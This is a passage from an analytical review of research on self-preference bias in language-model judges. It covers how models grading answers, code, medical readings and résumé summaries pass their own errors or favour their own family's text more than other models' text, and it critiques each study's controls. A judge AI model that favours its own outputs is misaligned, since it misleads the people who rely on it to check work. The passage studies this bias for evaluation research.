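The MMLU results also suggest that when judges can't determine the right answer, they choose the text that looks more competent. When Llama-3.2-1B was right and Qwen2.5-72B was wrong, Qwen chose its own answer every time. When GPT-4o was right and Qwen was wrong, Qwen chose its own answer only 21% of the time, so it was not simply sticking to its own answers. A model as weak as Llama-3.2-1B is often right by luck on multiple-choice questions, and its explanations may well be poor. Preferring the other text is then reasonable, even though it is the wrong choice in these cases.

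### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main experiment, the judges answered with a single letter. Chen and colleagues also let five of them reason briefly before answering, for roughly 100 to 240 tokens on MATH500. They then tried five DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which were built on matching Qwen and Llama models and trained to reason at length.

Brief reasoning lowered the undeserved rate of all five judges on all three tasks. The rate fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, but only from 73% to 69% for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU. The long-reasoning models usually had even lower rates. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-32B had a rate of 50% without reasoning and 30% with brief reasoning, while the long-reasoning model built on it had a rate of 5%.

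The first comparison is better controlled because the judge and the answers stay the same and only the reasoning changes. The long-reasoning judges are different models that wrote different answers and got different questions wrong. Even in the first comparison, a lower rate of undeserved self-preference may only mean that reasoning helps a judge spot wrong answers, whoever wrote them. When Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with votes for other models' wrong answers, the benefit of reasoning was inconsistent.

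Pombal and colleagues found a case where reasoning made a judge more accurate but increased its relative favouritism. On a test of following instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right verdict 84% of the time by default and 92% with low reasoning effort. But the ratio of its wrongful passes on its own text to those on unrelated models' text rose from 0.98 to 1.56, because reasoning removed a larger share of the wrongful passes on the other models' text.

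### A panel of models as the gold standard

Most text that models judge has no answer key. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues replaced the key with a gold judgment, the majority vote of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure was the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those same answers. They used 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (general requests), TruthfulQA and a set of German-to-English translations.

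Whether a model appears to favor its own answers can depend on the reference used for comparison. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen appears to overrate itself slightly compared with Llama's judgments of the same pairs, which gave Qwen 50.0%, but to underrate itself slightly compared with the panel's, which gave it 54.5%.

The measure assumes that a bias multiplies the odds of a vote. A bias that raises the win rate in an even match from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the judge's answers deserve to win 95% of the time, the same bias raises their win rate only to 96.6%. The same bias can therefore add 10 points in one match and 1.6 in another, which makes it hard to compare judges that faced different opponents.

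The main finding was that small models are more biased, but their results are better evidence of poor judging than of self-preference. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave itself 41.7 points more than the panel did, and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1 points more. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer 50% of the time, so it would also show a gap of 42 points if the panel preferred its answers 8% of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B was very likely choosing at random, since in the reproduction by Roytburg and colleagues it put an average probability of 49.8% on its own answer when the panel preferred the other one.

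### The panel has tastes too

Using gold judgments to test whether a model judges fairly is circular if a panel of models made them, because the test measures the judge's bias minus the panel's. Chen and colleagues state that they must assume the panel members' biases are small or cancel out. Choosing the panel from other model families prevents its members from voting for their own text, but doesn't remove the biases they share.

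The measure partly tests whether a judge's preferences match the panel's. Suppose all three panel members overrate answers with bullet points. A judge that writes plain prose and favors neither format will rate its own answers higher than the panel does, so it will look biased. A judge that writes bullet points and overrates them as much as the panel does will appear to have no bias.

To check the panel, people compared 100 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They preferred the larger model 63% of the time, the panel preferred it 66% of the time, and the two agreed on 74 pairs. Two raters voting independently at those rates would agree on about 54, so the panel's judgments are informative but far from reliable enough to treat as correct answers. The three-point difference in win rates is larger than several of the biases the study reports. Both models come from one family,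 so the check can't show whether the panel prefers one developer's style to another's, which is the error that would matter most here.

Judges can share errors even where taste has no role, and a majority vote doesn't cancel shared errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at instructions and code tests that every model in their study had failed, so any passing verdict was a mistake. Agreement among five judges from five model families, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for the instructions and 0.15 for the code tests.

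Taste could also explain the results of Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, and the two models favoured their own answers by only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own chat versions, trained on different data, favoured theirs by 6.1 and 7.6 points. Similar training may have given the models more similar tastes, though it may also have made their answers harder to tell apart.

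### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues also used checkable facts, but their judges assessed one text against one criterion at a time. Twelve models served as both writers and judges. For IFEval, a test with 541 prompts, the criteria were instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, the judges decided whether a program would pass a given test, with 5,685 tests taken from 177 coding problems.

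On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges wrongly passed their own failures at a higher rate than other models' failures, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. Some judges had little room to show a preference. Gemma 3 27B, for example, approved nearly everything, including 95% of its own failures and 88% of other models'. GPT-5 had the highest ratio between the two rates, 1.47, but this was based on just 7 wrongful passes in 32 failures.

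LiveCodeBench gave much larger effects. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of those of unrelated models, a ratio of 20. The next highest ratio was 6, for gpt-oss-120B, and two judges had ratios below 1. However, ratios make strict judges look extreme. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.34, but it passed 78% of its own failures and 58% of other models', a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 17 for gpt-oss-120B. The reported range for GPT-5's ratio, 17 to 25, is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 337 failed tests were independent. One faulty program can fail many tests, and a judge that misreads the program will probably be wrong about all of them.

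A strong programmer's bugs are harder to find, which could explain a high ratio without any favouritism. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Harder bugs explain part of the effect but probably not all of it. The rest could still be a blind spot, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may catch the other model's bug while repeating the misunderstanding that caused its own.

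The test of subjective criteria, such as tone, used HealthBench. No program can check these criteria, so the reference was again a majority vote of models, this time five. The panel included models from the judges' own families, which hides some of the bias. Removing the judge's family from the panel raised gpt-oss-120B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67.

With the full panel, the ratios on HealthBench ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. Self-preference was therefore no higher on subjective criteria than on code tests, though the references differ too much for a strict comparison. Within HealthBench, judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health.

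After correcting for each judge's general severity, GPT-5's final score for itself was about 4.6 points too high out of 100, while five of the twelve judges scored themselves slightly too low. Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate judge on this test, overrated itself the most, by 10.9 points. It also overrated its larger relatives Gemma 3 12B and 27B by 8.5 and 5.8 points, but overrated the two weakest writers, both Llama models, by less than 2. Poor judgment alone would make it overrate weak writers in general, so this pattern looks more like a preference shared within the Gemma family.

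## The judge's own mistakes compared with another model's mistakes

A judge may vote for its own wrong answer for two reasons unrelated to who wrote it. The judge has already failed to answer the question correctly, so it may be unable to tell which answer is right and choose more or less at random, or it may repeat its original mistake when judging.

A commenter on a forum post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) described how a model's beliefs could make it more lenient toward its own answers. To grade an answer, a model in effect answers the question again and checks whether the two results match. Two attempts by the same model match more often than attempts by two different models, as would be true of one person taking an exam twice.

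Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, but a model picks B on 70% of its attempts, A on 20%, and C and D on 5% each. The same model then marks answers to this question by solving it again and passing any answer that matches its new one. Most of its own wrong answers are B, so it passes 62% of them. If another model's wrong answers are split evenly between B, C and D, it passes only 27% of those. The model looks 35 percentage points more lenient towards itself, although it would pass B 70% of the time whichever model had given that answer.

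Models do repeat their errors in this way. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, the model that wrote it answered the question again without seeing its first attempt. It made the same error or a compatible one in 76% of cases and answered correctly in only 8%.

A judge might accept its own wrong answer because it is guessing or because it believes the answer is right, and these explanations need different controls. A judge that guesses will accept any wrong answer about equally often, so another model's wrong answers are enough to measure guessing. Controlling for belief requires another model's answer with the same mistake, since a judge that believes the mistake will tend to accept it whoever wrote it.

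### Replacing the judge's answer with a stand-in

Roytburg and colleagues designed a test around the first control and used the second as a check. The test has five steps:

1. The judge and an opponent answer the same questions. The experimenter keeps those where the opponent's answer is better, according to an answer key or a gold judgment.
2. The judge compares its own answer with the opponent's in both orders. The experimenter records the probability that it votes for its own, averaged over the two orders.
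3. The experimenter replaces the judge's answer with a stand-in answer, which is one by another model that also lost to this opponent on this question. The opponent's answer stays the same, and the judge compares again. If there are several stand-ins, the experimenter averages the results.
4. The experimenter subtracts the second probability from the first.
5. A paired *t*-test checks whether the average difference is above zero.

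In symbols, let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the judge votes for answer *y* over the opponent's answer to question *x*. Then

*d*(*x*) = *s*(*x*, judge's answer) − average of *s*(*x*, stand-in answer)

*t* = mean of *d* ÷ (standard deviation of *d* / √*N*)

where *N* is the number of cases. For example, a judge might give its own wrong answer a 60% chance of beating the right one, and give three stand-ins 55%, 50% and 45%. The difference *d* is then 10 points. The other 50 points are what it would give to wrong answers in general.

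Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies and applied the test to the resulting 37,448 comparisons. The first, by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, used checkable answers, and the second, by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, used gold panels. In the third, by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged news summaries. In the fourth, by Mahbub and Feng, judges chose between answers to questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading test.

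### What the subtraction leaves

Six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged answers to the general requests in AlpacaEval, always with Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent. These are their average votes for answers that the gold panel considered worse:

| Judge | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for stand-in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
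| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges vote for other models' losing answers as often as for their own, so they seem to be guessing. The 32-billion-parameter judge rarely votes for a losing answer, but it votes for its own losing answers twice as often as for other models'.

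According to Roytburg and colleagues, stand-in answers account for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier studies measured. This figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 results, leaving out the four on news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured the stand-ins over its own answers. The calculation also treats every vote for a judge's own losing answer as self-preference, though a judge choosing at random would cast some of those votes too. The remaining gap in percentage points is more informative. In the same 50 results, judges gave their own losing answers 38.8% of the vote on average, 4.8 points more than they gave the stand-ins.

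Counting the summaries, 28 of the 54 results remained statistically significant, while 21 were zero or negative. If no judge favoured itself, fewer than three should have passed the test by luck. The results vary widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for stand-in | Difference | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
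| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

On MATH500, seven of the eleven judges showed no excess at all. On MMLU, seven of the eleven showed a significant one.

The choice of opponent also matters. When Mistral-7B was right and Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on a maths problem, Qwen chose its own answer 99.6% of the time. That figure overstates its self-preference, because Qwen also chose the stand-ins about 95% of the time, rejecting Mistral's right answers almost regardless of which model wrote the wrong ones.

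### How well the stand-ins match

Two answers that lose to the same opponent need not be equally bad. For the news summaries, the substitutes for GPT-4's own answers came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models. Their summaries may have lost by smaller margins than GPT-4's. If so, the −17.8 shows that GPT-4 preferred better summaries, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 treats its own.

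For strong judges, the mismatch could be in the opposite direction. A strong model's wrong answers may be better argued than those of weaker stand-ins, and any judge might find them more convincing. The difference would then grow with the judge's ability, as it does among the Qwen models, even if no model favoured its own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues offer some reassurance. The judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.85 with those of their stand-ins, and leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family hardly changed the results. They also repeated the test on maths, facts and code with two stricter kinds of stand-in. One kept only stand-ins that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, which controls for belief in that answer. The other kept only stand-ins from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Below are the differences in points for four of the eleven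 judges, with standard errors in brackets:

| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | +3.2 (3.8) |

(The first column doesn't match the averages of the main results, and for Gemma even the sign differs, so it is safest to compare figures only within this table.)

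When the stand-in gave the same wrong answer, three judges still clearly favoured their own version. The other eight, including Gemma, had self-preference scores below zero. Belief in the final answer can't explain the three exceptions, because both texts gave that answer, but belief in the reasoning behind it or a preference for their own wording could.

The check with the closest models gives the finding weaker support. The difference for Qwen2.5-32B drops to one standard error above zero, and only Qwen2.5-72B stays about two standard errors above. Roytburg and colleagues take both checks as confirming their main result. That seems right for the weaker judges, where little was left to explain, but the evidence that strong judges favour their own mistakes depends a good deal on which stand-ins one accepts.

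It also rests on few cases, because strong judges make few mistakes. Even on MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B contributed only 50 wrong answers. Nearly all the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, Llama 4 Scout, is from 2025. Today's models would make even fewer mistakes on these tests, so repeating the experiment with them would require harder questions.

The gold judgments for translations, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval came from the same three-model panel that Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues used. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of its members ranged from 0.60 to 0.68. GPT-5 alone judged the summaries. If a panel marked down the judge's style, stand-ins written in other styles wouldn't correct for that. All six results on translation and TruthfulQA were significantly positive, compared with 16 of the 33 on maths, facts and code, so some of the difference may come from the panel.

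### Uncertainty and reasoning

To see whether judges were guessing, Roytburg and colleagues measured the entropy of their votes, which is 1 bit for a judge split evenly between two answers and 0.47 bits for one that leans 90 to 10. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers were usually just as undecided about the stand-ins from another model, with a correlation of 0.85. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges were less certain when their own answer was the worse one than when it was the better one.

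Both findings fit the idea that many undeserved votes are guesses. They are weaker evidence against self-preference, because entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge favors. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer with 80% probability, and for a stand-in in its place with 20% probability, the entropy is the same in both cases.

When five judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the difference between their own and stand-in answers was smaller for all five on MMLU and for four on code. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 on MMLU. The paper's discussion describes a rise on MMLU, but its figures show a fall. On maths, the difference was larger for three of the five, and Qwen2.5-14B's went from −2.8 to +18.4. The runs with reasoning include many more wrong answers, 122 against 28 for that model, so part of the change may come from different questions. A judge that works through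 a problem may also repeat its original mistake and become more confident in it.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, look for equally good answers instead of using wrong ones. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to a question count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.

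Each model then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders. The measure has two parts:

- ρ = the share of pairs containing the judge's own answer in which it picks its own answer both times
- ρ₀ = the share of pairs of other models' answers in which it picks a target answer, named in advance, both times

The self-preference score is β = ρ − ρ₀. All the answers in the baseline pairs must also be equal in quality to the judge's own. To check whether a model can judge at all, Yang and colleagues gave it 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. These are the results for eight of the thirteen models that chose the better answer at least 80% of the time:

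| Judge | ρ | ρ₀ | β | Right on clearly unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 | 85% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
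| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Of all twenty models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. Neither writing well nor judging well went with a score near zero. (The study also breaks the scores down by type of task, but its two tables for this contradict each other.)

Subtracting the baseline corrects only for judges that choose by the order of the answers. It does not remove a judge's general liking for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Every pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, it has chosen one of the two targets, whatever its reason. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent.

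Suppose a judge always prefers an answer with bullet points to one without, and otherwise picks whichever comes first. Half of the other models use bullet points. If the judge uses them too, it consistently picks its own answer over half of the others, so ρ is 0.5. Half of the outside pairs mix the two styles, so ρ₀ is 0.25 and β is +0.25. If the judge doesn't use bullet points, ρ is 0 and β is −0.25. A style preference alone can therefore produce scores about as large as almost any in the study, in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply prefer a style it doesn't write in.

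The matching of answers by quality is also rough. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini's scores differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of the answers, so they are too imprecise for the limit used to call two answers equal. Still, when three people grouped 1,000 answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs, even though these were deliberately close cases. Setting the limit anywhere between 0 and 0.75 also barely changed LongCat's or Claude's score. Poor matching on quality is therefore a smaller concern than taste.

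The study's many negative scores are compatible with the results of Ansari and colleagues, whose eight judges all ranked their own answers higher than other judges did. A judge can rate its own answer below an equally good one from another model and still rate it higher than other judges do.

Yang and colleagues also had judges choose a winner on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving an overall verdict. In four judges with high scores, this reduced β by 31.5% on average and by 69.9% for LongCat. Asking for an explanation first sometimes raised β slightly. Since β includes taste, the reduction may mean that judges paid less attention to style, regardless of who wrote the text.

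### Mistakes about medical images

Jin and colleagues ran a larger comparison of how models judge their own wrong answers and those of other models. Six models produced 20,394 wrong answers to questions from five collections of medical images. Each model then checked all of these answers one at a time, without being told which model wrote them, which gave 122,364 verdicts. Because all the answers were wrong, every pass was a mistake. A regression adjusted for how readily each model passes answers in general and how convincing each model's wrong answers are.

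All six models passed their own errors more readily than other models' errors. The odds ratios ranged from 2.3 for Lingshu-7B to 8.5 for MedGemma. A model that passes 60% of other models' errors would pass 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

A second experiment tested whether the models simply favoured everything they wrote. It used 1,200 answers, half of them right, and collected 7,200 verdicts. On average, models passed their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was 17.6 points. Their preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0).

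The models behind that average differ widely. The preference was 26 points stronger on wrong answers for Gemma-4-E4B, about the same on both kinds for Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma, and 7 points weaker on wrong answers for Phi-4. The result also depends on whether the preference is measured in percentage points or in odds. These models pass nearly all of their own right answers, which leaves little room for a larger percentage-point gap on right answers. Measured in odds, the preference was no stronger on wrong answers for four of the six models, and no single model's result was significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiments clearly show that these models favour their own answers, but the evidence that they do so more when they are wrong is much weaker.

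Differences in method may explain why this result differs from that of Roytburg and colleagues, whose smaller judges mostly showed no excess on maths, facts and code. Jin and colleagues did not require the other models' wrong answers to make the same mistake. A model that repeats its own error three times out of four will pass it more often simply because it believes the answer, as in the multiple-choice example. Jin and colleagues accept that shared blind spots or answer style could explain their result. Their models also saw one answer at a time, whereas the judges in the other study also saw the right answer, which may have made a mistaken belief easier to drop.

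The reason for the favouritism matters less to a hospital that wants a model to check its own readings. The check fails whether the model passes an error because it would make the same error again or because it recognises its own writing. A second model that makes different mistakes might catch the error.

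## Human writing and related models as comparison texts

An experimenter who wants to know whether a judge prefers its own text has to compare that text with something. Many studies use human writing, others use text by an unrelated model, and a few use text by a sibling, meaning another model from the judge's own family. A judge may have a liking for machine prose in general, for its family's prose, or for its own, and each comparison picks up a different mixture:

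| Comparison | Likings that could put the first text ahead |
|---|---|
| Own text against human text | machine prose, family, self |
| Own text against an unrelated model's | family, self |
| Own text against a sibling's | self |
| A sibling's text against an unrelated model's | family |

Suppose a judge model adds two points to any machine-written text and another half point to any text from its own model family, but nothing more to its own text. It will rate its own text 2.5 points above an equally good human text and 0.5 points above an equally good text from an unrelated model. It will give the same score to an equally good text from another model in its family, and only this comparison shows that the judge doesn't favor its own outputs specifically. The texts may still differ in quality, so each comparison also needs other judges to score the same texts.

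### Résumés with a rewritten summary

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations. Job seekers had posted them on LiveCareer, a résumé-building website, before language models were widely used. Nine models each read every résumé without its opening summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves, and wrote a new one of 30 to 80 words. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human-written one for the same person, in random order and without authorship labels, and had to pick the stronger candidate.

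The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the human one. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below, in which the models only polished the human summary.

| Judge | Raw gap | Gap after controls | Raw gap, polished summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 |
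| Qwen-2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −11.0 |

GPT-4o chose its own summary 98.8% of the time. Xu and colleagues describe the positive gaps as models being 26% to 98% "more likely" to choose their own summaries, but these figures are percentage points. A gap of 26.1 points means that a model chose its own summary about 63% of the time and the alternative 37%. Xu and colleagues also suggest that self-preference grows with model size. However, the smallest model chose almost at random, and a judge that can't tell two summaries apart will show no gap regardless of any bias.

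A regression on the differences between the two summaries in each pair controls for length, long words, tone, pronouns and other features of style, and for how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé in wording and meaning. These controls miss anything that word counts don't capture, such as whether a summary is convincing. They may also remove real self-preference, if a judge favours its own text because of its style.

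The adjusted gaps may also be too small because of a coding mismatch. The raw odds that GPT-4o picks its own summary are 82 to 1 and the adjusted odds are 10 to 1, which is about half on a logarithmic scale. For all nine models, the adjusted log-odds are between 44% and 54% of the raw ones, even for judges with almost no gap. It would be odd for the controls to remove about the same share every time, but the pattern would make sense if the software coded the two sources as −1 and +1 while the formula for the gap assumed 0 and 1. Some standard errors also suggest this. Llama-3.2-1B's is 0.030, while 2,245 pairs should give at least 0.042 with 0/1 coding. If this mismatch occurred, GPT-4o's adjusted gap is about 98 points and the controls changed almost nothing.

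### The human ratings and the shortlist

Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. Three people rated each of six kinds of pair, 30 pairs per person. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B chose their own summary over the human one in every rated pair, including those where people thought the human one was better, so by human standards some of the preference was undeserved. But this evidence comes from at most 30 pairs per model, and a model that picks its own summary 98% of the time would, on average, choose the human one less than once in 30 pairs. The tasks also differed, because people could open the full résumé and were asked which summary represented it better, while the models had to pick the stronger candidate from the summaries alone.

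To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated a shortlist. In each run they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the one the judge wrote. The judge then picked four of the ten entries. They ran this 30 times per occupation with each of three judges, and the model-written entries had an advantage of 23% to 60%. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in the automobile trade and agriculture.

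These figures are also differences in percentage points, so "23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted" understates them. If they compare shares of the shortlist, a 60-point gap means model-written entries took an average of 3.2 of the four places, four times as many as the 0.8 that went to human ones.

The paper presents this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer. But the simulated pool included no summaries by any other model, so we can't tell whether applicants who used a different one would have done just as well.

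### What the human comparison leaves open

The model-written summaries often contained more information. In one example from the paper, the human summary mentions the goal of a customer service job, a friendly attitude and network troubleshooting. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé lists a degree, two languages and four earlier jobs. A judge that sees only the summaries and is looking for skills and experience has good reason to choose GPT-4o's. The summaries were also only loosely matched for length. Half of the human summaries had 50 words or fewer, while the shortest GPT-4o-mini summary had 49.

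The polishing experiment controls for much of this by having the models improve the wording of the human summary without adding or removing facts. The gaps shrank but stayed between 79 and 93 points for the six strongest judges, so missing facts can't explain most of the preference. The polished versions still added some claims. For example, Llama-3.2-1B turned one applicant's customer service experience into a record of "driving business growth".

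The remaining effect is a strong preference for a model's wording over a job seeker's. The human comparison can't show whether this preference depends on the judge having written the summary itself. If GPT-4o chose any competent model's summary over the human one 98.8% of the time, the table would show the same gap without any self-preference. To test this, one would have GPT-4o compare DeepSeek's summaries with the same human ones.

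The study does include direct comparisons between models, and their results are far less uniform. One can read them by looking at how the two authors judged the same pairs:

| Summary chosen | By its own author | By the other author |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's over GPT-4o's | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3's over Llama-3.3-70B's | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-4o's over Llama-3.3-70B's | 73% | 49% |

DeepSeek appears to favour its own summaries over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's even more often than DeepSeek did. In the two pairs with Llama, each judge chose its own text more often than the other judge did, and the differences totalled 31 and 23 points. The judges mostly agreed on polished summaries. DeepSeek and Llama preferred their own version to GPT-4o's in 76% and 80% of pairs, and GPT-4o also chose theirs about three quarters of the time. DeepSeek and Llama still differed by 15 points when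 comparing their own summaries with each other's.

After the controls, DeepSeek's gaps in its own favour were 12.0 points against GPT-4o and 15.5 against Llama. GPT-4o's were 4.9 against Llama and −17.9 against DeepSeek, and both of Llama's were close to zero. The human ratings provide little evidence here. The first version of the paper reported a significant self-bias of 12.92 points for Llama when compared with GPT-4o, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.44 to 13.39, which is too narrow for thirty pairs. The current version reports 12.94 points, with an interval from −21.89 to 47.27.

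Xu and colleagues tested two remedies, both in comparisons with human summaries. Telling the judge not to consider whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced the adjusted gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. The instruction was meant to disrupt self-recognition, but it would work equally well against a general preference for machine-written text. The second remedy, a majority vote with the two smallest Llama models, reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. This reduction may be little more than the effect of added noise, since two voters choosing at random would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time and halve its raw gap without making any judge fairer.

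### Comparing the judges with people

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) focused on models' preference for machine-written prose. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a human and once by a machine. The study used 109 products from a shopping site, 100 papers and 250 films, and the models saw each pair in both orders.

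The machine-written product texts came from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement. For the papers, the models wrote an abstract from the full text, and the researchers asked them to match the human abstract's length because their first attempts were two to three times as long. For the films, the models received only the title and year.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are the percentages of choices that went to the machine-written description:

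| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

If machine prose were simply better, people should prefer it too, and they did to some extent for papers and films. The gap between the models' and people's preference for machine prose is therefore a better measure of bias than the models' percentage alone. That gap was 53 percentage points for products described by GPT-4 and practically zero for films described by GPT-3.5.

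The human baseline is small, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. People could also say they had no preference. More fundamentally, models and people may differ in taste, for instance if models give more credit for a full list of features. The baseline also doesn't help isolate self-preference, because the models judged each other's texts as well as their own. The judges barely favoured product descriptions by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral over human ones, so their preference for machine text depends on which model wrote it.

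Order effects may hide part of a judge's preference for machine-written text. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, Llama-3.1-70B chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Suppose a judge picks the first item in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the machine's text in 90% of the rest. Averaged over both orders, it will pick the machine's text only 58% of the time.

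### Text by a relative

Using another model's text as the comparison rules out a general preference for machine prose, but a judge may still prefer the style of its own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured this family effect separately from self-preference by never letting a judge rate its own text. They used two sizes of model from each of four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. On 194 prompts, judges from every family compared text from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

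Every model family scored higher with its own judge than with the other three. The gain was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama, all statistically significant. On average, judges gave their own family 55.1% of the available support and other families 48.3%. Order reversals turned more than half of the pairs into ties, so the real preference may be larger than measured.

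Quality doesn't seem to explain the family effect. Controlling for each model family's strength, answer length and similarity of style barely changed it. Three researchers also labelled 400 pairs without knowing who wrote them. One was excluded under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Adjusting for their verdicts left the effect the same size, but the labels are noisy and the two researchers agreed only moderately.

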